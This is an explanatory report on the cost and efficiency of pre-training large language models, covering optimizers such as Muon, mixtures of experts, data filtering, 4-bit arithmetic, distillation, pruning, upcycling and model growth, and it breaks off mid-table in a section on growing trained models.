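Training can be less stable for a large model than for smaller ones. Google's PaLM had loss spikes that Google did not see in its smaller models. In the first phase of pre-training its flagship, the K2-Horizon team went back to an earlier checkpoint 13.8 times per 100,000 steps, compared with at most 1.2 times for four of the five smaller models.

One possible reason is that wider layers allow larger outliers. Networks usually rescale the values in each layer to a typical size of about 1, but a single value can still reach the square root of the width. The limit is 16 for a width of 256 and 78 for the flagship's width of 6,144. In four of the smaller models, but not in the flagship, the K2-Horizon team lowered this limit by rescaling the values in groups. The team reports that training became much more stable.

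However, the 7-billion-parameter model needed more than three times as many of these returns as the 32-billion-parameter one, though both trained on the same batches in the same order. Size therefore doesn't fully explain them. A stable run at one size is weak evidence that a run at another size will be stable, even if that model is smaller.

A smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden rise in a test score. Suppose a model has to get all 20 steps of a task right. If its success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from about 1% to 36%. A small model may fail almost every attempt with either of two training recipes, so the test can't show which is better. The loss on correct solutions is more informative because it falls before the model can complete the task.

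Even an accurate prediction of loss does not show which abilities will appear. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a model with a loss of about 0.76 on the company's internal test began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-4's loss on the same test was about 0.91. A scaling law could have predicted when a model would reach 0.76, but not that such results would appear at that loss.

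The finished model also depends on post-training, which a pre-training ladder does not cover. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with equal base-model loss, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about half as fast as they did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35–75%). Loss is therefore a good measure for comparing pre-training recipes but a poor predictor of the final product's capabilities.

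Developers usually test changes one at a time, but a full run combines them, and they can interact. Two changes may solve the same problem, as Canon layers and Gated DeltaNet's memory seem to do, so using both adds little. A change may also need a different learning rate from the one that suits the rest of the recipe. Ten possible changes make 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations, too many to test even with small models.

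Testing just two settings together takes many runs. To choose the flagship model's batch size, the K2-Horizon team did 54 small runs, trying nine learning rates with each of two batch sizes at three model widths. The smaller batch size lowered the final training loss by 2.7–5.1%, but on text outside the training data it lowered the loss by at most 1.1%, and at one width it raised the loss slightly. Based on these results, the team halved the flagship's planned batch size.

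A developer can catch some bad interactions between changes by training an intermediate-size model with the complete recipe before the full run. This would show whether the changes work together, but not which one causes the problem if they don't. It is also expensive, and it can miss problems that appear only at the final size, as OpenAI reportedly found before GPT-5.

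## What makes a single run cheaper?

The cost of a run is its computation, 6ND, divided by the speed the chips actually reach and multiplied by the price of chip time. A developer can therefore lower the cost by using fewer active parameters, training on fewer tokens, doing more operations per second, keeping the chips busier, or paying less per chip-hour. Halving the parameters, the tokens or the price halves the cost, but this is a real saving only if the finished model is just as good.

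### Fewer active parameters

Each layer of a transformer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately and holds most of the layer's parameters. A mixture of experts replaces this network with many smaller ones, called experts. A small matrix called the router computes a score for each expert from the token's current values. The token then goes only to the k experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs:

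output = Σ gᵢ × Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Here x is the token's values, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is a weight based on that expert's score. Many models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) gives the dimensions of one such model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. It has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and every token uses 8 experts per layer. Each expert has three 2,048 × 768 matrices, or 4.7 million parameters in total.

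| | Parameters per layer | Parameters in 48 layers |
|---|---|---|
| All 128 experts | 604 million | 29.0 billion |
| The 8 experts a token uses | 38 million | 1.8 billion |

Attention and the vocabulary add parameters that every token can use, which brings the model to about 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Training this model takes a tenth of the arithmetic needed for a dense model of the same size.

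The real saving is smaller than tenfold, because the dense model would probably be better. A fair test would compare the mixture of experts with a dense model of equal quality. DeepSeek-V3 used a twelfth of Llama 3.1 405B's computation, but the two models also differed in their data and training methods, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the experts.

The design also requires memory and communication that 6ND doesn't count. The chips must store all the experts, including those that a given token doesn't use. They must also send each token's values to the chips that hold its experts and bring the results back. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips holding them become a bottleneck, so developers add a small term to the loss that penalises uneven routing.

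Each expert also learns from only part of the batch. With 8 of 256 experts active and even routing, each expert receives 1/32 of the tokens, or about 3 million from a batch of 100 million. Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA point out that this makes very large batches easier for the experts to handle. The attention layers still process the whole batch, so they limit how large it can be.

### Fewer tokens through better data

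A model learns little from spam, navigation menus and repeated copies of an article. Developers can reduce the number of tokens needed by extracting text from web pages more cleanly, removing duplicates, and training a small classifier to pick out useful documents.

Patel and Han measured how much this has helped. They chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to Ai2's OLMo 2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which a classifier had filtered from a much larger web crawl.

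The researchers trained models with compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best model size at each budget. Losses on different collections of training data are not comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They calculated the gain from a newer collection by dividing the compute required to reach a given score with the 2019 collection by the compute required with the newer one.

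At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data produced a 12.0-fold gain from 2019 to 2025, about three times the 3.7-fold gain from better model recipes.

This may not hold for a full run. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. A developer that needs so little text can be very selective. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on over 5,000 times as many tokens, and a developer that filtered as strictly at that scale might have to repeat the remaining text dozens of times. Patel and Han also expect poor text to harm large models less, because large models have capacity to spare.

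Small runs also understate the value of model improvements. Many of the most important ones, such as mixtures of experts and fixes for unstable training, make large runs possible, and a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP hardly needs them.

The choice of benchmark matters too. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this partly to OLMES, which consists of questions in ordinary English. A programming test might have ranked the collections differently. The experiment is good evidence that data mattered a lot for small models, but it does not justify applying the three-to-one ratio to leading models.

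### Fewer tokens through better updates

A better optimizer can reach the same loss with less text. Most developers have used AdamW, which treats every weight separately. For each weight, it keeps a running average of the gradient (the slope that backpropagation computes) and another of the gradient's square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate whether its gradients are large or small.

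Muon treats each matrix of weights as a whole. A matrix of averaged gradients can be broken down into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value:

M = UΣVᵀ

U and V contain the directions and Σ contains the strengths. Usually a few directions are much stronger than the rest. Muon sets all the strengths to about 1, which leaves UVᵀ as the update, so the model also learns from the weak directions.

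Take a matrix with only four weights:

| | Averaged gradients | AdamW's first update | Muon's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 5.05, 4.95 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom row | 4.95, 5.05 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

The gradients combine a strong direction and a weak one. In the strong direction (strength 10), all four weights move together. In the weak direction (strength 0.1), the two diagonal weights move one way and the other two move the opposite way. AdamW moves all four weights equally, so its update loses the weak direction. Muon's update contains both directions at equal strength.

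Breaking down a large matrix exactly would take too long at every step. Muon instead divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries and then repeats a calculation known as Newton–Schulz iteration. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, give the usual version:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

This uses only matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly. It leaves the directions alone and changes each singular value s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Five repetitions have the following effect:

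| Singular value at the start | After five repetitions |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.47 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 |

Strengths that differed by a factor of ten end up nearly equal, but the weakest remain far too small. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) tracked singular values in models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the values in some late layers shrink almost in proportion as models grow. Five repetitions would then be too few for those layers in a very large model, and DeepSeek-V4 used ten.

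The extra arithmetic is small if the batch is large. For an m × m matrix, each repetition takes 6m³ FLOP, while training the matrix on a batch of B tokens takes 6m²B FLOP. Five repetitions therefore increase the arithmetic by a fraction 5m/B, which is 0.5% for a width of 4,096 and a batch of 4 million tokens.

Muon's computational overhead is 47% with a width of 384 and a batch of 4,096 tokens. Akhtar and colleagues used these dimensions for the larger of their two language models, which had 33.6 million parameters. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on the same amount of text, but its update step took more than half of the training time, so AdamW reached a lower loss in the same time. Akhtar and colleagues used a basic implementation on one GPU and warn against applying the result to large models.

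### Does Muon's advantage last as models grow?

Controlled tests disagree about how much compute Muon saves and whether the saving shrinks with size.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives and tuned each optimizer separately. The best alternatives, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The twofold speedups over AdamW claimed in many earlier studies partly reflected a poor baseline. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could also double its speed.

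*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* reports a steady advantage for Muon over nearly the same range of sizes. The researchers scaled Muon's learning rate with the μP rules and made its weight decay inversely proportional to width. When they instead used a scaling suited to AdamW, Muon's advantage at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1.

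| Test | Model size | Compute that AdamW needed, relative to Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 0.1 billion | 1.4 times |
| Wen and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 1.1 times |
| *Hyperparameter Transfer* | 0.19–1.4 billion | About 1.4 times |
| *Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* | Up to 6.7 billion (0.81 billion active) | 1.55 times |

The last row comes from *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), which found that loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate for both optimizers and that Muon's advantage was a constant factor. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that a constant factor saves the same share of compute at every size, whereas a faster rate of improvement would save a larger share with each doubling in size.

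Poorly scaled settings could explain some of the decline that Wen and colleagues found, but they also trained on up to eight times as much text per parameter as the 20-token rule prescribes. At that ratio, two related optimizers, Kron and SOAP, overtook Muon. A developer that trains far past the optimum can't assume that Muon will keep the advantage it has at 20 tokens per parameter.

In the largest comparison, Khona and colleagues trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, on trillions of tokens. The Muon and SOAP optimizers consistently did better than AdamW. With batches of up to 100 million tokens, AdamW's results got worse, while models trained with the other two still learned well from each token. A developer can use more chips at once if larger batches still help, which is a separate benefit.

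A lower pre-training loss may not produce a better finished model. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that, with enough pre-training text, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon. AdamW overtook Muon at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models. If this trend continues at full size, it could cancel Muon's saving for heavily overtrained models. DeepSeek and Moonshot chose Muon for models with more than a trillion parameters, which shows that it works at that scale but not how AdamW would have done.

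A saving of 10–35% is therefore a reasonable expectation for Muon, based on factors of 1.1 to 1.55.

### More operations per second

Chips do arithmetic faster on numbers with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values, but a 4-bit number can take at most 16. To make such coarse numbers usable, a training program divides them into small blocks and stores a scale for each block. In NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, a block has 16 numbers, and each number is the block's scale multiplied by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign.

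Rounding introduces errors, and always rounding to the nearest value can push the updates in one direction. Stochastic rounding avoids this by rounding up or down at random. For example, it rounds 4.5 down to 4 three-quarters of the time and up to 6 one-quarter of the time, so the average is still 4.5.

*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a model with 430 million parameters trained on 12.8 billion tokens. The ranges cover different rounding methods.

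| Calculations done in 4-bit numbers | Increase in loss over 16-bit training |
|---|---|
| Backward pass only | 0.32–0.72% |
| Forward pass only | 0.94–1.22% |
| Both | 1.07–1.69% |

*Hyperparameter Transfer* notes that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. By that measure, using the best fully 4-bit method is equivalent to losing about a fifth of the compute. If 4-bit arithmetic tripled the speed of training, it would still be well worth using at this size.

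It may not be worth using in a full run. Earlier scaling laws treated rounding as a loss of parameters or tokens, which a developer could make up for with a larger model or more text. Kim and colleagues add two terms that never shrink:

L = (A(ρ_N N)^−α + B(ρ_D D)^−β)^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E

The factors ρ_N and ρ_D reduce the effective numbers of parameters and tokens. The terms ε_f and ε_b are the lasting errors from rounding in the forward and backward passes.

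Rounding weights can cause a lasting error. Suppose the ideal value of a weight is 0.25, but the forward pass can use only whole numbers, so the best available value is 0. The program keeps a precise copy of the weight and updates it using gradients calculated at the rounded value. The gradient pushes the weight up at 0 and down at 1, so the rounded weight repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0 for as long as training continues.

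A fixed error takes a larger percentage of extra compute to offset as the reducible loss gets smaller. With the refitted Chinchilla exponents, making up for an error of 0.01 takes about 6% more compute when the reducible loss is 1.0, and 44% more when it is 0.16.

Kim and colleagues used their formula to find the best mix of 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, assuming that 8-bit arithmetic is 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit. If 4-bit arithmetic is 3 times as fast, the best choice for the forward pass changes from 4-bit to 8-bit at a budget of about 10²⁰ FLOP. The backward pass can stay in 4-bit up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP because it makes up two-thirds of the computation and its rounding errors do less damage.

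Both thresholds are far below the training budget of a leading model, so by the formula, 8-bit numbers are the better choice for full runs. The formula predicted the losses of held-out runs better than an earlier law did, with a squared error up to 11 times smaller. But the largest training run behind it used only about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the prediction for the backward pass extrapolates to 250 times that amount. Better rounding methods or faster 4-bit chips would change the thresholds.

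Faster arithmetic speeds up only part of the run. If matrix multiplication takes 60% of the time and becomes three times as fast, the whole run becomes only 1.7 times as fast. DeepSeek-V3 used mostly 8-bit numbers but did about as many operations per second on each chip as Llama 3.1 405B did with 16-bit numbers, probably in part because its chips had slower connections and its mixture-of-experts design required more communication between them.

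Some combinations of number formats bring no extra speed. *DeepSeek-V4* describes storing the routed experts' weights in 4-bit numbers and multiplying them by 8-bit values. Current chips do this no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, though future chips could do it a third more efficiently.

### Higher utilisation

Raising utilisation from 35% to 45% would cut a run's cost by 22% without changing the model. The main way to raise it is to have the chips communicate and calculate at the same time. For its expert layers, DeepSeek wrote a single program that overlaps arithmetic, memory access and the exchange of tokens between chips.

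A large cluster can use its processors almost as efficiently as a small one. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes training a model with 220 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, on the Aurora supercomputer. Each of Aurora's GPUs is made up of separate processors called tiles. Going from 384 to 12,288 tiles reduced the work done per tile by only about 10%. The result was similar when the router was forced to give every expert the same number of tokens, so uneven routing was not the main cause of the drop. However, the researchers increased the batch size along with the number of tiles, which avoids the problem of splitting a fixed batch among more tiles.

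Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a developer already at 35% can improve it by less than a factor of three. Savings in computation have no such obvious limit. In the NanoGPT speedruns, programmers compete to train a small model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* used AI tools to estimate the computation behind successive records and found that most of the time saved came from using fewer FLOP.

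Nous Research, an AI company, also reduces the work per token by having its model read and predict groups of neighbouring tokens, instead of single ones, for the first 20–40% of training. Training then continues as usual. The company's paper, *Efficient pretraining with token superposition*, reports that this makes pre-training two to three times as fast in tests on models with up to 10 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. The finished model has the same structure as one trained normally.

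### Cheaper chip-hours and distant sites

A developer can lower the cost of chip time by owning its chips, designing them itself or signing a long rental contract. Cheap electricity helps less because electricity is a small part of the total cost.

Training across distant sites does not reduce the computation, and it requires the sites to exchange large amounts of data. If two sites each held a copy of Llama 3.1 405B and exchanged 16-bit gradients at every step, each would have to send 810 gigabytes every six seconds, or about a terabit per second. Training each copy separately for 100 steps before combining the changes would reduce the average traffic to about 11 gigabits per second, but the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less efficient.

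Distributed training therefore mainly helps a developer that can't get enough power or chips in one place. It saves money only if the scattered chips are cheap enough to make up for the extra networking and lost efficiency.

### Why separate gains do not simply multiply

Multiplying the savings from separate studies can overstate the combined saving, even though the cost formula is a product. Patel and Han found gains of 12.0 times for data and 3.7 times for models, which would multiply to 44. When they compared the 2019 recipe and data directly with those of 2025, the gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years.

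One effect for the recipe plus one for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores, and the study did not find that particular recipes needed particular data. But even a modest overlap or some noise in the scores can make a large difference when the scores are converted into compute.

One improvement can also change the best setting for another. *Hyperparameter Transfer* found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters was 9.6 for Adam and 7.4 for Muon. A developer that switched to Muon and kept the old ratio would lose part of the benefit. Some improvements also have drawbacks. A mixture of experts reduces arithmetic but adds communication, which lowers utilisation. Training with 4-bit numbers is faster but takes more tokens to reach a given loss.

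Poor baselines exaggerate the total further, because several methods can get credit for correcting the same mistake. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) compared standard Muon with a version that modifies weight decay. When both used the same settings, the modified version appeared to reduce compute by a factor of 1.52. After Xin tuned each separately, only about a tenth of the modified version's lead in loss remained. That share rose to 21% in the largest models tested, which had only 15 million active parameters.

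A developer can avoid these errors by adding each change to a well-tuned recipe that already contains the others, then comparing the complete new recipe with the old one.

### A base model for a fiftieth of the compute

Magic, a small company developing AI for coding and AI research, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) that it had matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model with about 50 times less compute, at a cost of about $0.5 million. Magic attributes the gain to tens of changes in the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. If there were 30 changes, each would have had to improve efficiency by about 14% on average, on top of the others.

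The price is plausible. The run used 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost about $250,000 on the H800s assumed earlier for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at the same utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour.

Magic measured the loss in bits per byte, the number of bits needed to encode a text divided by its length in bytes. A text's length in bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer, so this measure can compare models with different tokenizers. The test texts were private computer code, recent research papers with few citations, and step-by-step solutions to private mathematics problems. Kimi K3, another AI model, wrote the solutions, and Magic kept only those with correct answers.

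Magic removed any test document that shared a 96-character passage with its training data or closely resembled part of it. It could not remove overlap with other companies' training data, but any such overlap would have helped its competitors.

Magic trained models at four compute budgets, from about 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP, and fitted a curve to their losses. The compute ratio is DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute divided by the compute at which Magic's curve reaches the same loss.

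| Test text | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, bits per byte | Magic's 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP model, bits per byte | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics solutions | 0.678 | 0.647 | 127 |
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.202 | 48 |
| All research papers | 0.404 | 0.407 | 45 |
| Computer science papers | 0.437 | 0.425 | 120 |
| Engineering papers | 0.403 | 0.405 | 48 |
| Physics papers | 0.422 | 0.431 | 29 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.354 | 0.367 | 21 |

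The wide spread suggests that part of the gain comes from specialisation. Magic wants a model for programming and AI research, so it gave less weight to subjects such as local news, sport and facts about well-known people. DeepSeek built a more general model. The size of the advantage also depends on which model Magic's is compared with. On the mathematics solutions, its advantage over NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra was 15-fold.

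The ratios are also very sensitive to small differences in loss. Between Magic's two largest runs, ten times the compute reduced the loss on code by only 4%. At that rate, a 1% error in the loss would change the compute ratio by a factor of 1.8. The exact figure of 50 is therefore uncertain, but such an error could not account for the whole gain.

The $0.5 million doesn't include the research that made the run possible. Magic lists three earlier models that together used 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 41 times as much as the run that matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two-thirds as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro itself. That total excludes many smaller experiments.

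### Why savings go into larger runs

After matching DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Magic used its own recipe again for a run ten times as large, which cost about $4 million. It estimates that training an equally good model with DeepSeek's recipe would have cost more than $100 million. DeepSeek had similarly adopted Muon and a more efficient form of attention for V4-Pro while using almost three times as much compute as for V3.

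A developer can have good reason to spend as much on a training run after training becomes more efficient. Suppose every doubling of compute improves a model enough to earn the developer another $60 million. Going from a $50 million run to a $100 million run is worthwhile because it costs only $50 million more, but going from $100 million to $200 million would cost more than it earns. If a new recipe then makes training ten times as efficient, the developer gets a better model at every budget, but each further doubling of the budget costs and earns the same as before, so the best budget is still $100 million.

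The budget would grow or shrink depending on whether further improvements became more or less valuable as models got better. Competition pushes the budget up, because a developer that only cut its costs would soon have a worse model than a rival that used the same methods in a larger run.

Savings do not have to go into pre-training, as OpenAI's smaller final run for GPT-5 shows.

A more efficient training recipe reduces the cost for a developer that wants a model of a fixed quality. A university that needed a base model as good at code as DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have to spend around $16 million on the final run with DeepSeek's recipe. With Magic's recipe, if the university could get the details, the run would cost about $0.5 million.

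## How is the cost of one run spread over many models?

A developer pays for pre-training once, however many tokens it sells and however many models it makes from the result. The number of tokens it must sell to recover the cost is

break-even tokens = cost of the run / margin per token

where the margin is the price of a token minus the cost of serving it. With a $100 million run and a margin of $0.50 per million tokens, the developer has to sell 200 trillion tokens. At a trillion tokens a day, this takes 200 days. If a better model replaces this one after 100 days, the developer recovers only half the cost.

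| Margin per million tokens | Tokens needed to recover $100 million |
|---|---|
| $0.10 | 1,000 trillion |
| $0.50 | 200 trillion |
| $2.00 | 50 trillion |

The margin is an average over input and output tokens, which usually have different prices, and most tokens are input. *KITE* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Even excluding repeated input that the companies had stored, six leading models processed 10 to 16 input tokens for each output token.

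These token volumes cover only the final training run. If that run is a tenth of R&D compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, recovering all R&D compute takes ten times as many tokens.

A developer can also divide the cost among several models. If a $100 million base model is used to make four products that each need $10 million of further training, the average cost per product is $35 million. A fifth product is worth making if it earns more than the $10 million for its further training, because the developer has already paid for the base model.

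### Several releases from one base model

The simplest way to reuse a pre-training run is to post-train the same base model in different ways. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1, for example, cost about an eighteenth as much as pre-training DeepSeek-V3.

A developer can also train specialists separately and then combine them. For its flagship, *K2-Horizon* trained five copies of one model, each with reinforcement learning in a different area, such as search or scientific reasoning. Merging their weights into a single model took a few minutes and kept most of each specialist's gains. Merging works because the copies start from the same parameters, so each weight still has a similar role in all of them. A final round of fine-tuning addressed the remaining weaknesses. All of this post-training took 13.3 days.

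These methods don't change the model's size, so every version costs about as much per token to serve as the base model. A developer that wants a model that is cheaper to serve needs a smaller one.

### Training an old model on new text

Continued pre-training needs far less text than a new run. Zhou and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 6 trillion tokens and trained it further on less than 1% as many.

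By a rough calculation from the compute estimates, starting from the old model took about a quarter less compute than training a new one to the same final loss on the new text. For the mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, the saving was 64%. These figures cover only the loss on the new text, and a new model trained only to that loss would probably have learned much less about everything else.

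Continued training can also damage what the model learned earlier. When Zhou and colleagues set the learning rate ten times too high, scores fell most on reasoning tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Developers often mix in some of the original training text to limit the damage.

The benefit of further training also depends on how long the base has already trained. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, did more than 450 runs and fitted this formula:

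L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

D₁ is the number of tokens in the original training, and D₂ is the number in the further training. A larger D₁ gives a lower starting loss, but it also reduces the size of the exponent on D₂, so the loss falls more slowly as D₂ grows. The pattern held for code and mathematics, and when a quarter of the new mixture was original text.

The formula predicts that a less-trained base would eventually do better, but Liew and Kato found no clear evidence of this. Random variation in their longest runs was too large to tell. The prediction alone doesn't mean that a developer should choose a poorly trained base.

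### Making smaller models from a large one

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In ordinary pre-training, the student learns only which token came next in the text. In distillation, it learns the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens. If the teacher gives "floor" 50%, "mat" 30% and "sofa" 20%, the student learns that all three are reasonable. The penalty at each position is

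Σ p × ln(p/q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. The sum covers the whole vocabulary and is zero when the two models agree exactly.

Pruning removes the least useful parts of a trained model, such as whole layers, and keeps the remaining weights as the starting point for a smaller model. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the French company Mistral combined pruning with distillation. Mistral pruned a 24-billion-parameter model to 14 billion parameters and trained the result by distillation. It then pruned that model to 8 billion parameters and later to 3 billion, distilling again each time. Mistral released a base, an instruction-following and a reasoning version at each size, so nine models came from the original one.

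The new models trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3. The saving in computation is smaller than the saving in tokens because the teacher also processes the text. Training a 3-billion-parameter student takes about 18 billion FLOP per token, and a forward pass through the 24-billion-parameter teacher adds 48 billion, so distillation takes 3.7 times as much computation per token as ordinary training. With 3 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion, the total is still about 70% lower.

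On tests that used only text, the smaller models lost the most on factual knowledge:

| Test | 24B parent | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |

All three scored higher than their parent on MATH, so they must have gained something from the new training as well as from the parent. A stronger teacher did not produce a stronger student during pre-training, though it helped in post-training.

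In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared cut-down models with matching models trained from scratch, which Mistral did not do. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, removed half its parameters and trained it on 50 billion more. They also trained new models with the same smaller designs on either 50 billion or 250 billion tokens. The table gives average scores on eight tests.

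| What the pruning removed | New model, 50 billion tokens | Pruned model | New model, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole channels (Minitron-width) | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| Whole channels (FLAP) | 57.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 |

Pruning is clearly better when the large model already exists. If the developer has to train the large model first, the advantage mostly disappears. Comparing the two methods at equal token counts also makes pruning look better than it is, because the large model needs more computation per token. In the Minitron-width case, training the large model and then pruning it took about 62% more compute than training the new model from scratch on all 250 billion tokens.

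Pruning individual weights preserves the most ability, but it barely speeds up the model on ordinary chips. Pruning's advantage over training from scratch also shrinks as the developer removes more parameters. When Xu and colleagues removed 81% of the parameters, pruning was no better than training a new model from scratch with the same 50 billion tokens.

### Converting a dense model to a mixture of experts

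A developer can turn a dense model into a mixture of experts by copying its feed-forward networks, a method called upcycling. In a simple example from *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), the program cuts a feed-forward network in half and copies each half to make four experts. It sets the router to send every token to one copy of each half, so the new model initially gives the same output as the dense model. Further training can make the copies different.

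But identical copies are slow to specialise. In *Marco-MoE*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba addressed this when converting Qwen3-0.6B into two larger models. They cut each feed-forward network into four or eight slices, copied the slices to make 256 or 232 experts, and replaced some of the weights in each copy with random values. The larger model has 17.3 billion parameters but only 0.86 billion active ones. In a test on 100 billion tokens, a converted model learned much faster than one trained from scratch.

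The advantage may not have lasted for the full training run, which used 5.1 trillion tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Liew, Kato and Takase (2025) found the same kind of slowdown as in continued pre-training. The next table applies their fitted values to a dense model with a billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens and then converted to a mixture of eight experts, two of them active.

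| Tokens after conversion | Tokens a new mixture of experts needs for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10 billion | 16 billion |
| 50 billion | 50 billion |
| 100 billion | 84 billion |

Converting the dense model saves more than a third of the tokens in a short run. It saves nothing at 50 billion tokens, and at 100 billion it is worse than a fresh start. If the dense model did not exist yet, the 100 billion tokens needed to train it would count too, and a fresh start would take fewer tokens in all three cases.

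The break-even point depends on the models and the method of conversion. Ai2 now trains its mixtures of experts from scratch. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, explain that in an earlier Ai2 study, a model trained from scratch caught up with a converted one after about 500 billion tokens.

Conversion can also be a poor choice when there is very little new text to train on. In translation tests in *SPRI* (2026), earlier conversion methods did worse than fine-tuning the dense model because they had changed the model's behaviour too much for a small dataset to repair.

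### Growing a trained model

Growing a model means adding layers, experts or width to it after it has been trained, then continuing training. In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) grew a mixture-of-experts model from 17 billion to 70 billion parameters. They trained the original on about 600 billion tokens, doubled its layers and trained it on 300 billion more, then doubled its experts and trained it on a final 100 billion.

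Copies of layers 1, 2, 3 can be arranged as 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 or 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. The second order, which places each copy next to its original, gave better results for well-trained models. The weights tend to get larger from the early layers to the late ones, and this order preserves that pattern. When the researchers copied experts, they added a little random noise so that the copies could diverge.

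The grown model's average test score was 10.6% higher than that of a model trained from scratch with the same additional compute. That comparison leaves out the compute used to train the original model. In a smaller test, the researchers grew a 3-billion-parameter model to 6 billion and counted all the compute, and the two methods performed about equally well. Growth did worse when too little compute was left to train the larger model. The researchers advise using at least about as much compute after growth as before it.

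In September 2026, Hu and colleagues at the Chinese company StepFun ran a larger test that counted the compute used in both stages. They trained a mixture of experts with 33.8 billion parameters on 168 billion tokens, then used two copies of its layers to build a 67-billion-parameter model and trained that on 223 billion more tokens. For comparison, they trained two ordinary models from scratch with about the same total compute, 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

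| Model | Active parameters when writing | Training tokens | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 billion, from scratch | 1.48 billion | 443 billion | 1.6006 |
| 63 billion, from scratch | 2.02 billion | 335 billion | 1.5921 |
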